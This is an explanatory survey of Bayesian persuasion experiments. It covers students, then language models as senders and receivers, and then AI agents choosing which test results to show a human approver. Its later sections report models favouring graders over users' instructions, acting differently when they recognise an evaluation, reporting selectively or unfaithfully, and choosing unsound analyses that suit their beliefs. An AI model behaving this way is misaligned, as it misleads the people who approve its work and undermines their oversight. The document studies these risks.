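Individual senders also changed their behaviour once they had seen the ball. At 80 percent commitment with unverifiable messages, the correlation was 0.43 for the announced tests and 0.02 for the secret revisions. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 for the announced tests to 0.99 for the secret revisions.

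Receivers understood that they should put little trust in a weak commitment. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red when the announced test implied a posterior above one half than when it implied one below. With 20 percent commitment, the difference was only 6 points.

The theory gets the size of the effects wrong. With full commitment, verifiability should make no difference, but the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 without them. Receivers' mistakes explain only about a third of this gap. If senders had responded optimally to the receivers they faced, the correlations would have been 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 without them.

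### Commitment blindness

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behave as if they had no power to commit, a bias they call *commitment blindness*. When such a sender can make false statements, he announces that he will report "red" for every ball, and no rational receiver believes the report. When he can't make false statements, he announces that he will prove every red ball red and stay silent about the blue ones, which reveals the color of every ball. The same mistake therefore lowers the correlation when false statements are allowed and raises it when they are not.

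The treatments with 80 percent commitment made it possible to look for this bias by comparing each sender's announced test with his secret revision. About 30 percent of plays fitted the pattern when messages were unverifiable, and 33 percent did when they were verifiable. A dislike of lying could not produce the same gap, because it would make senders more informative when false messages are possible. Generosity is also unlikely to explain it, since a sender who always says "red" earns almost nothing and doesn't help the receiver.

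The experiment does not show why people make this mistake. They may misunderstand what commitment means or misjudge how receivers will respond. They may also copy their plan for the revision, the easier of the two tasks, into the announced test.

In theory, requiring verifiable evidence from a sender who is already bound to his test adds nothing, but in the laboratory it more than doubled the correlation. This gap gives an approver a reason to insist on such evidence.

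### Cards, envelopes and even odds

Nguyen (2017) made the game easier to understand in an experiment at the University of Arizona. The sender has two red cards and three blue ones and puts each card in a red or a blue envelope. The computer picks one envelope at random. The receiver sees how the sender filled the envelopes and the colour of the chosen envelope, then guesses the colour of the card inside. The receiver earns money for a correct guess, and the sender earns money if the receiver guesses red.

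The sender could put both red cards and two of the blue ones in red envelopes. The receiver would then see a red envelope 80 percent of the time, and the card inside would be equally likely to be red or blue. If he instead put both red cards and only one blue card in red envelopes, she would see a red envelope 60 percent of the time and be 67 percent sure that the card was red. The first plan is better only if she guesses red at least three quarters of the time at even odds. According to *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”* (Lu, 2017), receivers did so about 60 percent of the time. The first plan therefore yielded about 48 red guesses per 100 rounds, compared with up to 60 for the second.

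In the main sessions, 84 students played 80 paid rounds. Senders chose among four plans for filling the envelopes and could see each plan's average earnings. The theory correctly predicted receivers' guesses in 91 percent of rounds. Senders chose the best plan about a third of the time at first and about 70 percent of the time by the end. Lu adds that roughly half of the senders settled on the best plan, a quarter settled on another, and a quarter never settled. In Nguyen's earlier pilot sessions, which had more plans, fewer rounds and no information on average earnings, senders' choices looked random.

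Au and Li (2018) simplified the game differently, by letting the sender choose the receiver's posteriors directly, removing the need to calculate them. Fréchette and colleagues describe the experiment as having fixed partners and only ten rounds. Senders again hid some information on average, and receivers at a posterior of one half again guessed red only about half the time.

The standard assumption that an indifferent receiver accepts is wrong for these subjects, whatever the design. Indifference alone could explain an even split between accepting and rejecting, since neither guess is better. Some receivers may also have been punishing unhelpful senders, a possibility Lu finds in Nguyen's paper. If enough receivers reject at even odds, senders have to provide better evidence.

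### Too much trust in silence

The receiver can see how the sender's test works in all these games with full commitment, but often not in the disclosure models, where she has to work out what a missing result means. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, who found that receivers are not sceptical enough of senders who reveal nothing. Because receivers don't penalise silence enough, senders hide unfavourable facts, and unravelling stops short of full disclosure. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe the same pattern as common in experiments where the sender has one fact to reveal or hide.

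Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Fréchette and colleagues describe a study by Mathios of salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, but many high-fat ones did not. Sales of the fattest dressings fell once they had to be labeled, which suggests that buyers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

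### Evidence from a larger pool

A sender with plenty of evidence can show only the best of it instead of staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared these two tactics in an experiment with 414 students. The sender knows whether an urn is red or yellow, each equally likely, and sees some balls drawn from it, each graded from A to D. A red urn produces an A 45 percent of the time, a yellow one 10 percent of the time. Depending on the treatment, the sender can show the receiver one ball or up to three, but he cannot change the grades. The receiver then states how likely the urn is to be red, and the sender earns more the higher her answer.

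Senders showed only about two thirds of their balls when they could show all of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed and mostly picked the best ones.

Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives. When he had 50 balls and showed an A, their average answer was 64 percent. If every sender had shown his best ball, the right answer would have been almost exactly 50 percent, because 50 draws from a yellow urn nearly always include at least one A.

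When the urn was yellow, some senders held back the high grades that would have misled the receiver, which Farina and colleagues call *deception aversion*. In the treatment with 50 balls and up to three to show, 17 percent of senders did this. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best balls. Because of senders like these, an A carried somewhat more information than the theory predicts, though receivers still overestimated how much.

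Receivers' answers were 10 to 15 points too high when the sender was silent, and typically 5 to 12 points too high when the sender showed selected evidence. Selected evidence did more harm overall because receivers saw it in almost every round. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors with a simple model in which a fixed share of receivers take what they see at face value.

A rule that makes senders fill every slot would change little here, since senders with many balls already do so. Farina and colleagues suggest that an approver could instead specify which items she wants to see, as a recruiter can ask about particular parts of a candidate's work history. This leaves the sender with fewer items to choose from.

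### When a second try helps the approver

In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) gave the receiver a yes-or-no decision about a project. Cotton (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, describes a simple version of the game from an earlier paper by Degan, Li and Xie. A researcher draws one piece of evidence and can either report it or draw a second piece and report that instead. He should report a good first result and replace a bad one.

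Secretly repeating failed tests can help the approver. Suppose she approves a project when it is more likely to be good than bad, and a test gives the right answer three times in four. If 80 of 100 projects are good, a single honest test doesn't change her decision, because even a project that fails is 57 percent likely to be good. She approves all 100 and is right about 80. If the researcher secretly repeats every failed test and reports only the second result, a reported failure means the project failed twice. It is then only 31 percent likely to be good, so she rejects it, and she is right about 86 projects.

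When most projects are bad, however, secret second tries make the decision-maker less accurate. If only 30 of 100 projects are good, a single honest test of each lets her judge 75 correctly. With secret second tries, a pass no longer convinces her, so she rejects all 100 and is right only about the 70 bad ones.

Degan and colleagues found that the persuaders in their experiment manipulated the evidence and that decision-makers did not allow for this enough. The effects on decision-makers' earnings were still consistent with the theory, including the possibility that decision-makers gain from the manipulation. The persuaders did better than expected, and the ability to manipulate did not hurt them in some cases where the theory predicts it should.

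Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a game like the one in which an employer can check only one of a worker's two previous jobs. Receivers saw the sender's best evidence more often when the sender chose which claim they would check than when they chose for themselves, but they earned about the same either way.

### From students to professional approvers

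Nguyen points out that data from real cases rarely show what a persuader knew, which tactics he could have used or what each side wanted. An experimenter controls all three. Both groups of students, with and without verifiable messages, played for the same money with the same urn, so the rule about false messages must have caused the difference in what senders revealed.

The size of such effects is much less likely to carry over to a drug regulator or a judge. It varied widely even among students. Receivers with envelopes followed the theory in 91 percent of rounds, while those who read sliders guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the odds favoured it. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that it matters how the evidence is presented and how much practice receivers get. Professional approvers also have training, colleagues and written standards, and they have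 to answer for their mistakes, but none of these experiments measures how much that helps.

In other ways the students had an easier task than decision-makers outside the laboratory. They knew the prior exactly, and they learned the truth after every round. A licensing official has to estimate how many applications are sound and may never learn that an application she rejected was sound. Farina and colleagues told their receivers how many balls the sender could choose from, whereas doctors who read about antidepressants in medical journals could not tell how many trials were missing.

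In most of these experiments, random changes of partner also prevented senders from building or losing a reputation. The experiments with announced tests impose commitment, so they do not show whether real senders would keep to a test voluntarily.

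## Language models as persuaders in the same games

Since 2025, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the persuasion games that students played in the laboratory. Models can play thousands of rounds cheaply, and they can argue in ordinary sentences, whereas the students moved sliders or filled envelopes. The experiments help show whether a model acting as sender finds the partly informative test that is optimal in theory, and whether a model acting as receiver allows for the sender's bias.

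### Solving the game from its payoffs

Several of these experiments use a game about a professor who writes recommendation letters. One third of his students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 from every hire. The prior and threshold are the same as in the urn experiment, so the professor's best strategy is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all students hired.

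Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, tested five models on 87 versions of this game and related bargaining games, running each version 12 times. The theoretical answer was known for 62 of the versions. The correlation between the models' answers and the theory was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. Both are "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The other three were ordinary chat models, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

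When o3 played both sides and the professor made every proposal, the professor earned an average of 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. The prompt gave the rules and payoffs and instructed the model to be rational and self-interested, so the model only had to solve a well-defined problem. The solution may also have been in its training data, since the example is standard. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and later models may well do better.

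### The advantage of moving first

The professor knows how good each student is, and he chooses his policy before the employer responds. Lin and colleagues wanted to separate these two advantages. If the professor and the employer will deal with each other for years, she can threaten to ignore his letters until they become more honest. She loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because she gains nothing from the letters anyway, but none of his students would be hired.

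They would then bargain over x, the share of weak students he recommends, which can range from zero to one half. His payoff per student is (1 + 2x)/3 and hers is (1 − 2x)/3. If he moves first, he sets x at one half, so he gets two thirds and she gets nothing. If she could commit first, she would insist on x = 0, much as the regulator with free trials insisted on certainty, and each would get one third.

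When the two sides took turns proposing, the side whose proposal ended the bargaining earned 0.49 on average, compared with 0.66 when the professor always proposed. In an equivalent game about dividing a sum of money, the figures were 0.40 and 0.67. Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the sender's advantage comes from moving first.

The argument is sound in theory, but the experiment adds little independent support. For this part, Lin and colleagues used only the two models whose answers had already matched the theory, in effect using them as calculators. The averages for alternating proposals come from 12 runs with widely varying results and don't show how a real professor and employer would bargain.

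### Letters in plain language

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one model read a detailed description of a student and wrote a recommendation letter, and another read the letter and decided whether to hire the student. The paper also included the prosecutor and judge game. Designing an investigation in words was hard for the models, so the prosecutor chose which existing evidence to present. This makes the game closer to selective disclosure than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's original.

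Li and colleagues did not retrain either model. They treated each side's prompt, which might ask for a positive tone or more detail, as its strategy, and searched for better prompts in four steps:

1. Play each of the sender's prompts against each of the receiver's and record the average payoffs.
2. Calculate from these payoffs how often each side should use each of its prompts.
3. Ask a model to write a new prompt for each side that does better against the other side's current mix.
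4. Add the new prompts and repeat until neither side finds an improvement.

To imitate commitment, they copied the key parts of the sender's prompt into the receiver's. They also penalised the sender for recommending an action that would hurt the receiver.

After ten rounds of this search, the players' possible gain from changing strategy had fallen to about 0.1, averaged over 20 runs. The professor recommended the strong students and some of the weak ones, as the theory predicts. Results were closest to the theory when another model reduced each letter to "recommend" or "do not recommend", and slightly worse when the letters stayed as free text.

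Developers train most commercial models to be honest, and Li and colleagues found that such models struggled to hide or blur information. They therefore had another model score how much each letter concealed, and the sender revised its letter in response. Leaving out this step barely changed how often the sender lied by the end, so the search could evidently find ways to conceal information without it.

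Removing commitment also made little difference, which is harder to explain because in theory the employer should ignore letters written without it. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play lets the professor build a reputation. The model playing the employer may instead have given the letters too much weight, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. When the same employer dealt with the professor for five rounds and could look back at earlier letters, the professor became more honest, because too much deception led the employer to retaliate.

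### Stating the odds in conversation

People in conversation rarely publish a test in advance. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader instead says how likely it is to lie. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he will lie about it, and that otherwise he will admit it. He then says that the car is good. If half of all such cars are good and the buyer accepts his odds, she should now be 56 percent sure that this one is.

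Nothing commits the seller to those odds. A seller with a bad car could quote them and then lie every time, so in theory the buyer should treat the odds as cheap talk. A buyer who believes them is making a mistake unless she has some other reason to think they are true.

He et al. tested eight persuader models on 100 everyday scenarios, each ending in acceptance or rejection, and then ran another 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives acceptance rates for the larger set, in which the receivers' prompts explained Bayesian persuasion.

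| Persuader's method | Persuader knows the receiver's prior and payoffs | Both sides must infer them |
|---|---|---|
| States odds and shows the calculation | 98% | 89% |
| States odds in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Uses rhetorical appeals | 38% | 74% |
| Makes a simple appeal | 21% | 62% |

Much of this success had little to do with correct reasoning, because arithmetic persuaded receivers even when it was irrelevant to the decision. In a further test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver, receivers accepted 80 percent of offers that came with a correct calculation and 75 percent of those with a similar-looking but irrelevant one. Acceptance fell to 56 percent when the calculation was wrong, so the receivers did notice some errors.

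The presentation also affected how receivers responded to risk. When He and colleagues tripled the loss from a bad outcome, acceptance fell from 96 to 31 percent for messages with calculations, but only from 58 to 50 percent for those in everyday language. Twenty-five AI researchers who compared messages preferred the ones with stated odds 63 percent of the time. Some found a calculation authoritative even if they had not checked it.

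The success rate counts every acceptance, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how well receivers decided. The persuaders' prompts explained the method, so the models didn't have to discover it. In these experiments, models came close to the best partly informative test when someone had stated the game in numbers or searched for good prompts for them. None of the experiments shows a model finding that test unaided in open conversation.

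### Training models to persuade

Small models used the stated-odds method poorly even with instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, won acceptance 51 percent of the time with explicit calculations. When He and colleagues trained it on about 1,700 successful dialogues by DeepSeek-V3.1, its rate rose to 95 percent, close to the larger model's 98 percent.

A model can also learn from its own results through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it whenever an attempt succeeds. Cheng and You (2025) built a benchmark for this purpose in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using four collections of human debates and arguments. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver gives its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows how far four of the seven senders moved the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, across 475 cases.

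| Sender | Points gained after one round | Points gained after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You then trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against receivers not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B.

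The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points in a single round, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A model's persuasion score therefore means little unless the receiver is also reported.

Some of these shifts look too large for a rational receiver. The seven-point scale resembles the official who funds applications in proportion to her belief, where evidence cannot raise the average response. If the receiver picks the point nearest to its average view, rounding lets the sender raise the average response by at most one point. An average shift of 1.27 points therefore suggests that the receiver discounted the sender too little, unless its starting positions were badly wrong. However, 45 people who reviewed 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama-3.1-8B generally found the changes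 reasonable in direction and size.

The benchmark does not show whether training leads a model to the best test. The sender knows the state before it writes and is not bound to any rule. Cheng and You also do not compare its gains with the theoretical maximum. Most of the claims are matters of opinion, so it is hard to say what the true state is.

### Doubting claims but not omissions

A biased sender can mislead through what it says and what it leaves out. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game that allows both. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wants some of them to look better than they are. The receiver estimates every fact and earns more for accuracy. It can check half of the facts with tools, but each check costs money and the number of checks is limited. The sender pays a fee for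 each claim and a penalty for any lie that a reliable check exposes.

Five models played both sender and receiver across 30 versions of the game, with 90 rounds for each pairing. Receivers were willing to disbelieve the sender. After any checks, their final estimates differed from the sender's claims on facts that made up 41 to 56 percent of the total importance.

The models were much less suspicious of missing facts. Mahmud and colleagues measured this suspicion as a discount, the amount by which a receiver's estimate of an omitted fact fell below the average it should expect before hearing from the sender. The discount ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the smaller game, and was zero or slightly negative for three of the models in the larger one. Complete scepticism would be a mistake, because a sender may leave out a good fact to save the cost of claiming it. But a discount near zero is right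 only if senders omit good and bad facts about equally. The students who trusted silence too much made a similar error.

The sender behaved differently depending on how reliably its claims were checked. With Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, Mahmud and colleagues ran one variant with no checks and no cost for claims. The sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. In another variant, the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. The sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this variant, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

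Skill in one role didn't carry over to the other. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best senders and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini-3-Flash was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. Grok-4.1-Fast, one of the stronger receivers, improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave it a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. In the larger game, its checking costs fell by 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6.5 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

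### Receivers with human habits

A sender that practises only against rational receivers may be poorly prepared for people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, therefore gave models equations that describe common human errors. One, due to the economist David Grether, changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents. With two states it reads

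posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. A judge with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with β above 1 reacts too much.

These errors change the prosecutor's best investigation. The table is for the original prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5, with α = 1 and a prosecutor who knows the judge's β.

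| Judge's β | Innocent defendants incriminated | Convictions per 100 | Share of the convicted who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 42.9 | 70% |
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 69.8 | 43% |

A judge who overreacts to evidence convicts more than 60 defendants in 100, which a rational judge could never do. If the judge underreacts, the prosecutor has to provide better evidence, as happened with the sceptical students.

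Cheng and colleagues built their games from trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Large models such as GPT-5 could approximately follow the equations, but small models could not do so consistently. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' errors in belief by 26.5 percent in settings outside the training range.

Without special instructions, the large models' beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule, but the order of the evidence influenced their verdicts. They convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when prompted to apply Bayes' rule. Only the verdict after the third and last round isolates this effect, because before then the court has seen different evidence under the two orders.

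Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's exponents to the verdicts in 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, to test whether the equations helped models imitate real decision-makers. Stronger models with the fitted equation matched the real verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1 percent more often than models given only a description of a judge to imitate. This does not prove that the court reasoned this way, since different ways of reasoning can lead to the same verdict.

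Small senders trained against a mix of these receiver types changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than senders trained only against Bayesian receivers, and the advantage held against GPT-5-mini. All the receivers in this test were models, so it is unknown how much the training would help against people.

### Framing: wording that carries no evidence

In the classic theory, a phrase that the sender uses in every state cannot change a rational receiver's belief, but advertisers and lawyers clearly think wording matters. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds the effect of wording to the theory as *framing*. The sender chooses the framing message before he learns the state, so it carries no evidence about the state, but it still shifts the receiver's prior. For example, a clothing brand's slogan for its whole range is framing. Its discounts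 on particular items can be evidence, because customers may know how they relate to quality.

A tiny shift in the judge's prior can change her decision. In one of their examples, the prior probability of guilt is 0.33, and the prosecutor's fixed test incriminates every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones (the printed version accidentally swaps the guilty and the innocent). An incriminating result leaves the judge just under 50 percent sure of guilt, so she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor's wording raises her prior to one third, the same result makes her exactly 50 percent sure, and she convicts about two thirds of all defendants.

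The prosecutor gains even more reliably if he can redesign the test to suit the wording. Suppose that in the original case, where 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, framing raises the judge's prior from 0.30 to 0.35. He can then incriminate 54 percent of the innocent instead of 43 percent, and she convicts 67.7 defendants instead of 60. Like the judge who started out overestimating how many defendants were guilty, she is right less often with the evidence (62 cases out of 100) than without it (70). The p/t limit no longer protects her, because the prosecutor can now influence her prior, p.

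Choosing both the wording and the test is easier in some ways than choosing the wording alone. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the test is fixed, finding even a near-optimal belief to induce is NP-hard in general, and a slight error about how the receiver will react can lose the sender his entire payoff. If the sender can also adjust the test, a small error reduces his payoff only slightly.

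The remaining difficulty is predicting how a phrase will change someone's beliefs, and Dütting and colleagues used language models for this. They invented an outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious customers. One model wrote slogans and product descriptions, and another estimated the probability such a customer would then assign to the clothes being stylish or durable. A third step scored the text's accuracy, and a standard calculation found the best discounts. The writing model used the resulting score to revise its text.

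GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both improved on the starting text, taken from the brand Patagonia. To check the models' estimates of readers' beliefs, Dütting and colleagues showed that text to 55 people and asked which descriptions of the clothes seemed more likely. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the average human answers, and Claude's ranked the descriptions in the same order as people did. This supports using a model to predict reactions to one piece of advertising. But the participants judged only the original text, so the improvement from the new slogans is a model's prediction about customers that nobody has yet tested on people.

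## A person approving work on evidence an AI selected

An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use other tools by itself, often tests the software it writes. It chooses which tests to run, how many times to run them and which results to put in the summary. A person then reads the summary and decides whether to approve the change. The agent is the sender, the person is the receiver, and the state is whether the change is sound.

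The maintainer who reviewed a contributor's changes could instead be reviewing an AI agent's. Sixty of every 100 changes are sound, and she approves a change only if she is at least 90 percent sure it is sound. She gains 1 from approving a sound change and loses 9 from approving a flawed one. If the agent aims only to get changes approved, commits to its tests and reports the results honestly, it can get an average of 66.7 of every 100 changes approved, 6.7 of them flawed, which leaves her with no net gain. How well this prediction applies to her depends on how closely a real agent fits these assumptions.

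### A fixed policy that the approver cannot see

Sender commitment requires the sender to fix his test in advance, and a deployed model does this better than most people. Until its developer updates it, the model responds to the same situation with the same probabilities. Because it usually picks its words partly at random, it can pass some flawed changes and fail identical-looking ones, just as the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates some innocent defendants and clears others.

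Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the receiver knows the test, which here is the agent's policy, but the maintainer doesn't see that policy. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can tell from them how often it will pass a flawed change. If further training made the agent pass a few more flawed changes, she wouldn't notice at first and would keep approving. Training that rewards approval could therefore push the agent towards reporting a pass every time. If she expected this, she would ignore its reports, as under cheap talk.

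She can still learn about the policy from its record if she eventually finds out which approved changes were flawed. If more than 10 percent were flawed, the chance of 29 sound changes in a row would be below 5 percent. To rule out a flaw rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, she needs 299 sound changes in a row. She must restart the count whenever the developer replaces the model.

The agent's record should come from ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A clean record on practice problems is therefore weaker evidence than an equally clean record on changes checked without notice.

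### Does the AI have a stake in approval?

A language model's basic design gives it no interest in a reviewer's answer, so any such interest most likely comes from training. Developers often have people or other models grade a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the graders like. A model that has learned to produce what graders like might also select evidence that an approver will like. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

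It is also quite possible that an agent has no stake in approval. Where automatic tests or careful experts do the grading, sound work may be the easiest way to a high grade. Training strengthens behaviour that earned approval in the past, but this need not give the agent a goal of winning approval in future. Even an agent that does want approval may not want it enough to mislead. In Little's cheap-talk model, a sender can report honestly as long as getting a yes makes up no more than half of what he cares about.

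When a reviewer approves by default, an agent with a stake in approval can only hurt its chances by testing its work, so it would stop looking for problems or leave them out of its summary. An agent without a stake would go on reporting them. A developer could look for this difference by giving the same agent the same work and changing only what it is told about the reviewer.

When the maintainer judges whether a change is sound, how the agent tests matters more than why it tests that way. If one in six flawed changes passes, a pass is equally strong evidence whether the agent wanted her approval or tested carelessly. The motive matters when she changes her rules for approval, because only an agent seeking her approval will adjust its tests in response.

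### Reports that are faithful only some of the time

An agent may report its results faithfully in most cases but not all, like the prosecutor who doctors some of his reports. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study what happens as doctored reports become more common. The receiver knows how common they are but cannot tell which reports are doctored.

In the yes-or-no case, every doctored report is a pass. Write χ for the share of reports that are faithful. Even if the announced test is perfect, a flawed change still passes with probability 1 − χ. The approver will accept a pass only if this probability is at most p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)), the share of flawed changes that a sender's best test lets through. So χ must be at least the cutoff found earlier for the maintainer's flaw-finding tool,

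(t − p) / (t(1 − p)).

For the prosecutor this threshold is 4/7, so he could doctor up to three reports in seven and still win convictions in 60 percent of cases. Below 4/7, approval falls to zero. The figures in the table follow from the article's model but do not appear in the article.

| Prior | Threshold | Share of reports that must be faithful | Approvals per 100 if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
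| 0.3 | 0.5 | 57% | 60 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 37% | 94.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 83% | 66.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 98.5% | 60.6 |

A strict approver therefore needs a very faithful agent. If the maintainer's threshold were 0.99 and 2 percent of reports were unfaithful, she would have to reject every change, including the 60 sound ones.

These figures also assume that the agent compensates for its unfaithful reports and that she knows how many there are. Suppose the agent keeps its old test, which passes one flawed change in six, but reports "pass" one time in ten regardless of the result. Ten flawed changes now pass along with the 60 sound ones, so she can be only 86 percent sure that a passed change is sound, and she should reject it. If she doesn't know about the unfaithful reports, she approves all 70 changes and is 30 worse off than if she had rejected them.

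Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop in the sender's payoff a "collapse of trust". They prove that it occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender can gain from persuasion.

A receiver can gain when the sender becomes less credible. In one example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and orders a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, 1 if it is at least 25 percent but less than 75 percent sure, and nothing if it is less than 25 percent sure.

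If the bank always publishes what it finds, the leader's best report leaves the firm either 25 or 75 percent sure that the economy is good. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm earns 0.25 on average, the same as without a report. If the leader can dictate one report in three, she has to order a fully accurate report to be believed. A bad report then proves that the economy is bad, and a good one makes the firm 75 percent sure that it is good. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's average profit rises to 0.33. If she can dictate more than a third of the reports, she can no longer persuade the firm to make the large investment.

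The firm gains because the leader has to disclose some bad news that the fully credible report left out, to keep her good news believable. An approver with two options and two states can't gain in this way, because the agent's best test already fails only flawed changes, so there is no further bad news to disclose. But a maintainer who could also order a limited release would have three options, like the firm.

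### Many judgements at once

One summary often covers many items. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much a person can gain from such a summary if an AI designs it to get as many approvals as possible. The person judges n items and scores a point for each correct judgment, so her threshold for approving each one is a probability of one half. The AI knows the correct answers and scores a point for each approval, whether or not it is correct. It commits to a rule for what it tells her, and she knows that rule. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI uses a rule that maximizes its own score, her score is at most 3/2 times what she would get from the prior alone.

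Let R be her average score, S the AI's average score, and P the expected number of good items. Let E be the number of errors she would expect to make if she had only the prior. If an item has prior probability p of being good, her chance of making an error on it would then be the smaller of p and 1 − p. The proof has three steps.

1. Add up both sides' points for one item. A yes to a good item brings them two points in total, a yes to a bad item one, a no to a bad item one and a no to a good item none. The total is never more than 1, plus another 1 if the item is good. Over all items, R + S ≤ n + P.
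2. Find a number of approvals that the AI can always get. It can draw a second, imaginary set of answers from the prior and show her both sets without revealing which is real. She considers them equally likely, so she says yes to every item that is good in at least one set. The chance of this is 2p − p² for each item, which is always at least p plus half her chance of an error. So the AI's best rule gives it S ≥ P + E/2.
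3. Combine the two. R ≤ n + P − S ≤ n − E/2.

So she makes at least half the errors she would have made without the AI. If she could judge 70 items in 100 correctly from the prior, the summary can raise this to at most 85. Her accuracy could rise by a factor of 3/2 only if she started at 50, which is no better than tossing a coin.

If the items are independent, she gains nothing. The AI can treat each item as the prosecutor treats a defendant and get P + E approvals in all. Substituting S = P + E into the first inequality gives R ≤ n − E, where n − E is her score without the AI.

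Correlations between the items can help the person by reducing the number of approvals the AI can get. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six items in which the AI could get 5.8 approvals if the items were independent, but correlations limit it to 5. The person gets 0.8 more right answers as a result, so her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the lowest ratio that holds in every case is between 1.26 and 1.5.

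The theorem limits how much she can benefit but does not guarantee that she benefits. If she knows the AI's rule, she can't do worse than she would by deciding on the prior alone, because she could always ignore the summary, but she can do worse if she misunderstands the rule.

### Conclusions that follow the agent's own beliefs

An agent with no interest in approval can still select its evidence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical data under different labels. In the medical task, they analysed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang called the exposure alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". The data contained a harmful effect, but an agent could shrink or erase the estimated effect by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication. Both came after the exposure, and a sound analysis would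 leave them out.

Three of the agents usually found harm from alcohol but not from the vaccine, in line with beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the unsound adjustment as its preferred analysis in 66 percent of vaccine runs and 6 percent of alcohol runs. After first running the sound analysis, it issued about four times as many further commands when the label was "vaccine".

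Different beliefs about alcohol and the vaccine might justify different methods. To test this, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same unsound adjustment made it look harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 preferred that adjustment in 12 and 20 percent of runs, respectively, when the exposure was labelled alcohol, and never when it was labelled a vaccine. Claude often tried it under both labels but never preferred it. At least some agents seem to have judged the method partly by its result.

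GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the unsound adjustment in either dataset. In its reasoning, it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results, which is close to what commitment requires. However, labels influenced its conclusions in a separate task about election fraud.

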